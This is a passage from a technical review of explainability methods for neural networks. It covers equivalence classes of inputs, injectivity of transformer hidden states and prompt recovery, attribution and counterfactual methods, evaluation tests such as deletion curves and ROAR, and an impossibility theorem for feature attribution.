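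Salman and colleagues mainly used ImageBind, a model that places images, text and other kinds of data in one embedding space. Its 630-million-parameter image network comes from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Each image has 150,528 numbers and each embedding has 1,024, so at least 149,504 directions are null. They call the remaining directions, at right angles to these, the normal space. The largest singular value of the Jacobian gives the greatest change in the embedding per unit step. They checked this kind of estimate against the changes produced by actual steps, and the two agreed well.

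The embedding hardly changed along 10,000 random null directions. Along the directions the matching procedure chose, it changed about 100 times as fast as along random directions and about 10,000 times as fast as along null ones. This is why the search can succeed with a change to the input that people don't notice. The search took about 25,000 steps with a small step size and about 3,000 with a larger one.

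The resulting pictures looked like the starting image but had almost exactly the embedding of the target. ImageBind classified altered pictures of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry as the target, a boy with a tench (a kind of fish). It classified an altered cat as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda or a zebra, depending on the target. Any classifier that receives only the embedding must make nearly the same mistake, whatever its labels. The procedure also worked when it started from random noise, and on several other vision transformers, including BEiT, DEiT and Swin.

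This is much stronger evidence of large-scale equivalence than an almost unchanged comment. But nearly equal embeddings are not enough to put two images in the same equivalence class as Benfenati and colleagues define it, because the definition also requires a path between them along which the output stays constant. The matching procedure does not follow such a path, since it moves through the normal space, where the embedding changes quickly. Salman and colleagues constructed one path of intermediate images with matched embeddings and plotted the cosine similarity along it. This makes a connection plausible, but cosine similarity ignores the length of the embedding, and a path whose embeddings match only within a small tolerance could still cross between nearby classes.

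### Piecewise linear or only nearly linear

Salman and colleagues describe the sets of equivalent images as large piecewise linear subspaces. This description would be right for a network with only linear layers and ReLU, because its equivalence classes consist of flat pieces. Salman and colleagues attribute the non-linearity of transformers to ReLU and softmax, and acknowledge that softmax makes the linear description approximate.

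Vision Transformers normally use GELU, which is curved, instead of ReLU. Layer normalisation divides each vector by a number that depends on the vector, and attention multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. None of these operations is linear on any region, so there is no reason to expect these models' equivalence classes to contain flat pieces.

The singular values correctly predicted the effect of small steps, and the similarity between embeddings changed roughly in proportion to how far one image had been turned into its altered version. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. These measurements suggest only that this distance is fairly long for these networks, so a long null step may introduce little error but still introduces some.

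### Noise that matches a photograph

The starting point of a search largely determines what the equivalent inputs look like. Salman and colleagues mostly started from photographs and found inputs with small, invisible changes. Feather and colleagues started from white noise and made model metamers that matched a photograph's activations at a late layer but were unrecognisable to people. The network's equivalents of a cat photograph therefore include a church photograph with invisible changes and an image close to noise. A single walk from the original is unlikely to reveal this range.

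The excessive invariance is most extreme in the invertible classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues, where an image can be changed to look like another photograph without changing any of its 1,000 logits. SiMEC's results on transformers are compatible with invariance on this scale but don't demonstrate it. Its walks were short and ended near the starting image, so they would look the same even if no large change to the image preserved the output.

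These findings also limit what equivalence can explain. If almost any image can produce the same output as a given photograph, then finding one equivalent image reveals little about what the network uses. A person can instead learn from a recognisable change that should affect the output but doesn't, such as replacing a cat with a church.

### Different prompts, different hidden states

For text, one result seems to point the other way. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that standard text-generating transformers almost surely give different prompts different hidden states at the last token. The proof has four steps:

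1. For two prompts, take the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the network's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a power series.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, a set so thin that a random point has no chance of landing in it.
3. For any two prompts, one can write down parameters that give them different hidden states, so the function is not zero everywhere.
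4. Random initial parameters therefore avoid the thin set with probability one, and gradient descent cannot move them into it in any fixed number of steps.

The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so the conclusion holds for all pairs of them at once. It can fail if someone deliberately creates a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below one millionth. The smallest distance in the last layer was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.02 for Phi-4-mini. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

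SIPIT, an algorithm based on this result, recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. It tries tokens for the first position until the hidden state matches, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It uses a gradient to choose which tokens to try first. For GPT-2 and prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. In principle, the last hidden state alone determines the prompt, but nobody has an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state alone.

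### How both results can be true

Nikolaou and colleagues compare prompts, which are isolated points in embedding space. Benfenati and colleagues follow surfaces through the whole space, where almost no point corresponds to a prompt. A function can give every prompt a different output and still be constant along such surfaces.

An equivalence class can extend through thousands of dimensions and still contain only one real text. The function f(a, b) = a + √2 · b is a simple analogy. If a and b can be any numbers, f is constant along every line on which a falls by √2 whenever b rises by 1. Each of these lines contains at most one pair of whole numbers, because √2 is irrational.

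In the continuous embedding space, some different inputs must share even their last hidden state. In a model with 768 numbers per token, a 20-token text has 15,360 input numbers, but its last hidden state has only 768. A continuous function from more dimensions to fewer cannot give every input its own output. Where the Jacobian has full rank, inputs with the same last hidden state form a surface of 14,592 dimensions. Nikolaou and colleagues distinguish the continuous space from the set of prompts, and recommend viewing language models as functions of token sequences instead of embeddings. Their theorem covers decoder-only models and Benfenati and colleagues used BERT, but the same reasoning about surfaces and isolated points applies to both.

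Because of rounding, a BERT classifier with two labels must give an enormous number of token sequences exactly the same stored probability. Single precision can represent only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, while BERT's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, although most of them are nonsense. Rounding does not force hidden states to coincide, because they have far more possible values than there are sequences.

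Rounding can still cause collisions if it is coarse enough. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number with 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none with 4 bits, but they rounded the weights instead of the activations. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different network whose activations can still take almost any value, while rounding the activations maps nearby hidden states to the same few values.

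For explanations, near-collisions matter more than exact ones. The function a + √2 · b gives 0 for (0, 0) and about 0.005 for (99, −70), so two distant points can be almost equivalent. Von Strauss measures near-collisions in language models by dividing the distance between two hidden states by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. The lowest ratios fell further as prompts became longer, so longer texts should be a better place to look for different inputs that a network barely distinguishes.

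### Prompts that are almost equivalent

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to outputs. It studies models that pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers may come to prefer cats too. Hu and colleagues wanted to recover the instruction from the numbers. They argue that two different instructions almost surely lead to different output probabilities, even though the softmax alone could map different hidden states to the same probabilities. With unlimited data, only the true instruction would then fit the data perfectly.

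In practice they looked for instructions that fit almost as well. Their method, SALVE, first optimises 128 free embeddings that correspond to no words. It then puts them where the instruction would go and asks the model to repeat its instruction. The model writes several candidates for each sentence, and SALVE keeps those that best predict the numbers. Benfenati and colleagues measure how well a decoded text preserves the output. SALVE offers another answer to the decoding problem by using such a measurement to choose the text.

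The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and four animals. The loss in the table is the average negative log probability of the number sequences, so lower is better. The last column shows how often the model named the right animal when asked about its favourite.

| Instruction | Loss on the numbers | Names the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The true instruction | 0.410 | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% |
| GBDA, which optimises tokens with gradients | 0.452 | 9% |
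| The model's default instruction | 0.516 | 5% |

GBDA's instructions close about 60 percent of the gap in loss between the default and the true instruction, and SALVE's close about 75 percent. On questions about animals, GBDA's instructions have almost no effect, while SALVE's work nearly as well as the true instruction. Two instructions can therefore be nearly equivalent for one kind of question and very different for another. Similarly, two inputs that get the same probabilities from a classifier may no longer be equivalent when another task uses the classifier's hidden states.

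## How the methods relate, what they cost and how they are tested

The methods share much of their mathematics. The Jacobian that SiMEC uses to find null directions also contains every gradient map, and a counterexample to a robust explanation is a counterfactual.

### Gradients and eigenvalues

If a network has a single output f, its Jacobian has one row, the gradient, and the pullback metric is g = ∇f ∇fᵀ. Multiplying the gradient by this matrix gives

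g ∇f = ∇f (∇fᵀ ∇f) = ‖∇f‖² · ∇f.

The gradient is therefore an eigenvector of g, with eigenvalue equal to its squared length. All directions perpendicular to it are null. The 2024 preprint by Benfenati and colleagues scores each token by the largest eigenvalue of the metric for that token's embedding. With one output, this score is the squared length of the token's part of the gradient, so the eigenvalue heatmap ranks tokens in the same order as gradient length does.

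With several outputs, the metric is the sum of one such product for each probability p_k, and its largest eigenvalue λ satisfies

max_k ‖∇p_k‖² ≤ λ ≤ Σ_k ‖∇p_k‖².

Suppose a step of length 1 in some direction of a patch embedding moves 0.2 of probability from "dog" to "horse" and leaves "cat" unchanged, while other directions have no effect. The gradient of the "cat" probability gives this patch a score of zero, but the patch's eigenvalue is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The heatmap measures how strongly the class probabilities as a whole respond to a patch, not how much the patch supports the predicted label.

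In the preprint's example, BERT labelled a comment offensive, and the tokens with large eigenvalues were the classification token, "politicians", "corrupt" and a piece of "deceitful". Benfenati and colleagues point out that their scores use all the network's parameters and no arbitrary perturbations. Both points are also true of a plain gradient, so they are not reasons to prefer the eigenvalues to gradient length.

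### Boxes inside a decision region

A robust explanation certifies that a box of inputs lies inside a decision region, whereas SiMEC follows a surface on which the probability is constant. In the small example network, fixing x1 at 1 and letting x2 and x3 vary by up to 0.8 gives a square in which the label is always "yes" but the probability varies. The inputs in the square that keep the original probability of 0.881 form the curve x2·x3 = 1.

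Neither set contains the other. The equivalence class extends outside the square, for instance through (0, 3, 1). A box lets each feature vary independently, so the probability can be exactly the same everywhere in it only if the free features have no effect within their ranges. Along the curve, the probability stays the same because a fall in x3 cancels each rise in x2.

A proof of robustness covers every point in the box, while 1,000 steps of SiMEC produce only 1,000 points on the surface. SiMEC also cannot replace a verifier. The label never changes as long as the walk stays on the surface, so it never finds a counterexample.

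### SiMExp and the nearest counterfactual

SiMExp leaves the surface, but it has no target label and does not search for the shortest path. The 2025 version by Benfenati and colleagues says only that the change in probability "might possibly" alter the ranking of the labels and eventually the prediction.

The gradient of a target label's probability is a row of the Jacobian, and every row is a combination of the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, which are the directions SiMExp chooses from. A counterfactual search could therefore combine these eigenvectors to raise the target label's probability, instead of choosing one at random.

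Even the steepest direction doesn't lead to the nearest counterfactual. From (1, 1, 1), a straight line against the gradient reaches the boundary of the example network at (0.292, 0.646, 0.646), a distance of 0.868. The nearest boundary point, (0.238, 0.724, 0.724), is 0.856 away. The line to it is parallel to the gradient at the boundary point rather than at the starting point, so it includes a movement of about 0.12 along a null direction of the starting point. The difference in distance is small here because the function is simple. SiMExp can add much more distance by stepping in the wrong direction or by continuing past the boundary until it has taken all its steps.

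Turning SiMExp into a counterfactual generator would require adding a target, a stopping rule and a penalty on distance. The decoded result would also have to keep the new label.

Benfenati and colleagues compared SiMEC with trial and error, and their eigenvalue scores with two attribution methods. They built the trial-and-error procedure themselves because they saw no established literature on the task. The experiments in the preprint's main text include neither verified explanations nor a counterfactual generator. VeriX and SiMExp could be compared on a small digit classifier, since VeriX can handle one and SiMExp needs only derivatives. One could measure how far SiMExp moves the input before the label changes and compare this with the distance to the nearest counterexample.

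### The families side by side

| Family | Question | Access | Data or second model | Guarantee | Cost as the input grows | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Which parts mattered? | Outputs | A filler, sometimes other data | None for untested inputs | One run per part for occlusion; 2ⁿ sets for exact Shapley values | Scores on words or regions |
| Gradients | How sensitive is the output to each part? | Gradients | None; integrated gradients need a baseline | Exact for very small changes | One backward pass per output | Maps are often noisy |
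| Robust explanations | Which parts suffice? | Weights | None for balls; neighbouring words for boxes | Proof for every allowed change | About one proof per feature, each possibly exponential in the number of ReLU units | Good if few features remain |
| Counterfactuals | What would change the label? | Outputs, often gradients | Usually a generative model | The new label, once the network confirms it | Grows with the length of the search | A whole text or image |
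| Equivalence classes | What keeps the probabilities the same? | Gradients of all outputs | None for the walk; a decoder to read it | Constant output in the limit of short steps | n³ per step as published; far less with few outputs | Depends on the decoder |

The example network at (1, 1, 1) gives these results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Occlusion and gradient, for the score z | 2, 1, 1 |
| Shapley values and integrated gradients, for z | 2, 0.5, 0.5 |
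| Eigenvalue scores, for the probability p | 0.044, 0.011, 0.011 |
| Smallest robust explanation, range 0.8 | Fix x1 |
| Another minimal robust explanation, range 0.8 | Fix x2 and x3 |
| Nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance | (0.238, 0.724, 0.724) |
| Counterfactual that changes only x1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| Equivalence class | 2·x1 + x2·x3 = 3, which includes (0, 3, 1) |

All the attributions rank x1 first, and lowering x1 to 0 changes the label. But (0, 3, 1) also has x1 = 0 and keeps the original probability, because its larger x2 offsets the lower x1. The attributions don't show this trade-off. The equivalence class describes it exactly but doesn't identify x1 as the most influential input.

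### How much computation an explanation takes

For a 20-token comment, occlusion needs 21 runs of the network, one on the original comment and one with each token hidden. A gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) used 50 steps for integrated gradients and 5,000 altered copies for LIME. With three labels and the small-matrix shortcut, 1,000 steps of SiMEC take up to 3,000 backward passes. The preprint's implementation took almost two hours per sentence to run 1,000 steps.

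Mikriukov and colleagues propose saving computation by first estimating whether an explanation is likely to be reliable. They use epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having seen too little relevant data. One way to measure it is to run the network several times with random units switched off and see how much the predictions vary. Uncertain inputs then get a more thorough explanation method or, if the budget is tight, no explanation. In the second case, the cost relative to explaining everything is

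q = m/d + (1 − ν),

where m is the number of runs for the uncertainty estimate, d the number for an explanation and ν the share of inputs left unexplained. With m = 50, d = 5,000 and ν = 0.3, q is 0.71, a saving of 29 percent. For integrated gradients with 50 steps, m/d is about 1, so the estimate costs as much as the explanation and the procedure saves nothing.

### Deletion and insertion curves

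Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare a result with, because that would require knowing how the network reaches its decisions. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews the automatic tests they use instead. It covers 362 relevant publications, sorts the tests into 41 groups and lists seven qualities that tests can measure: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

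Deletion and insertion curves measure fidelity, or faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network does. As in the tests of TRACE, parts of the input disappear or appear in order of their scores, highest first. The area under the curve of the label's probability should be small for deletion and large for insertion. For the example network with zero as the filler, two orders give:

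| Order | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.881, 0.500, 0.269, 0.269 | 0.448 | 0.269, 0.731, 0.731, 0.881 | 0.679 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0.881, 0.731, 0.731, 0.269 | 0.679 | 0.269, 0.269, 0.500, 0.881 | 0.448 |

Both tests correctly rate the first order as better. But they use only the order, so they cannot distinguish Shapley values from occlusion, which counts the interaction of x2 and x3 twice. They also run the network on partly hidden inputs, so they have the same off-distribution problem as masking methods.

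The deletion and insertion tests can favor different rankings even without that problem. Suppose a review contains "superb" twice and "gripping" once. The score rises by 4 if "superb" appears at least once and by 3 if "gripping" appears. The best insertion order starts with "superb", which raises the score most. The best deletion order starts with "gripping", because removing one "superb" changes nothing while the other remains. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, starting from TRACE likewise improved the insertion score on ResNet-101 but worsened the deletion score.

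### Retraining after removal

ROAR ("remove and retrain") removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Retraining avoids testing a network on gaps that were absent from its training data. If the removed pixels carried important information, accuracy should fall. Removing the same number of random pixels provides a comparison.

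The test needs a separate training run for each explanation method and each share of removed pixels. Comparing five methods at nine shares takes 45 runs, not counting repeats.

It also measures the information left in the data, which may differ from what the original network used. If the example network had an extra input x4 that always equals x1 but that the network ignores, a correct explanation would rank x1 first. After x1 is removed, a new network can learn to use x4 and do just as well, so the correct explanation would fail ROAR's test. The gaps left by removal can also reveal the label. If a method removes exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7, the new network can learn to recognize the digit from the shape of the gap.

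### Stability checks

A stability check changes the input slightly and compares the two explanations. Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to data in tables, deleted values or exchanged them between rows. They then ranked the features by the size of their scores before and after the change. One of their measures is Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ_i (R_i − R̃_i)² / (d(d² − 1)),

where R_i and R̃_i are the two ranks of feature i, and d is now the number of features. If the top two of four features change places, ρ is 0.8. Kendall's correlation, which counts the pairs that keep or reverse their order, is 0.67 in the same case, so it reacts more strongly to a single exchange.

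Across four datasets and five types of model, explanations were less stable where epistemic uncertainty was higher. Mikriukov and colleagues report that uncertainty also separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and that experiments on photographs of tomato leaves confirmed their findings.

Stability alone is weak evidence of an explanation method's quality. A method that gives every input the same scores is perfectly stable but useless, while the gradient of max(x1, x2) correctly jumps when the other variable becomes the larger one. A fair test would also measure how much the network's behaviour changes between the inputs being compared.

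### Human labels and user studies

Agreement with human labels measures plausibility, which is whether an explanation looks right to people. In the HateXplain test of the eigenvalue scores, Benfenati and colleagues averaged several annotators' marks, so a word that two out of three marked counts as 0.67.

Faithfulness and plausibility don't necessarily go together. In the four cases Dembinsky and colleagues describe, a sensible-looking heatmap may come from a good network and a good explanation method, or from a faulty network and a faulty method. A strange heatmap may be an accurate picture of a faulty network or a poor picture of a good one. Someone who judges by appearance reaches the correct conclusion in only one of the four cases. A method that scores well on human labels may therefore hide faults that an explanation should expose, such as the reliance on the header word "Posting" that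 LIME revealed.

User studies test whether explanations help people. In one common design, participants see some inputs, predictions and explanations, then predict the network's output for new inputs. A control group does the same without the explanations, and the difference in accuracy shows how much the explanations helped. The new inputs must appear without explanations, because an explanation can reveal the predicted label. The Polyjuice study used a similar prediction task.

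Asking people whether they like or trust an explanation is less informative. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people accept predictions more readily when they come with an explanation, often without examining it. Ratings of the same explanation also vary with the task and the participants' cultural background, and developers who judge their own methods are prone to confirmation bias. Dembinsky and colleagues still regard human studies as the gold standard for testing whether explanations help people, but want separate automatic tests for faithfulness.

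### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can answer a specific question about a network, such as whether raising one feature would raise the output. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the network is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

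In the example network at (1, −1, −1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give x2 a score of +0.5. But raising x2 from −1 to −0.5 lowers z from 2 to 1.5. The score is positive because the product of x2 and x3 is 1 at this input and 0 at the baseline. It correctly describes that difference, but would mislead a reader who used it to decide which way to move x2.

Even when the baseline is known, a complete method's score does not in general show whether the output rises or falls near the input. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 for both, but at x = 1 f is rising and g is falling. A third function, x − x², is also falling at x = 1, but its score is 0. Linearity extends these examples to networks with many features, because when a network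 uses only one feature, the method must give that feature the same score as if it were the only input.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the interval of interest. A black image or a varied training set normally satisfies the second part.
2. The possible networks include functions that behave in any way the user wants to test within the interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions if the behaviour inside the interval is also made of straight pieces.

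Now suppose a user wants to distinguish behaviour A from behaviour B, such as rising from falling, and has any rule for deciding from the scores. Specificity is the lowest probability of answering A among all networks with behaviour A, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering B among all networks with behaviour B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing. For any local behaviour and any score, the proof constructs a network that has both. Two networks with opposite behaviour can therefore have the same score, so no rule based on the scores can distinguish them.

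This guarantee concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such networks. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of functions, a·xⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time under certain baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions show if a feature should be raised or lowered and if the output is sensitive to it. They found the true answers by changing single features by up to 10 percent of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in accuracy on both questions in almost all experiments.

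Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image result deserves less weight, because each feature was a single pixel, and few users want to know what happens when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. The experiments also did not include transformers.

The theorem matters in practice when people read scores as predictions of what a change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The scores alone cannot justify this conclusion, though the theorem does not prove it wrong.

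Several kinds of inference remain possible. If the network is linear, the attributions determine its behaviour. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient reliably distinguishes features that affect the output from those that barely do, which complete and linear methods are not guaranteed to do. The theorem doesn't cover the eigenvalue heatmap either, but the heatmap's scores are never negative, so they don't show whether to raise or lower a feature.

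For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the network directly. Suppose its output can change by at most L per unit of input, and we want to know whether it changes by at least ε when one feature moves by up to δ. Their test tries n random values and reports an effect only if it finds one. It never reports a false effect, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

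1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 0.92. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a probability above 0.9. If the network is small enough, a complete verifier could settle the same question by proof for every value in the range.
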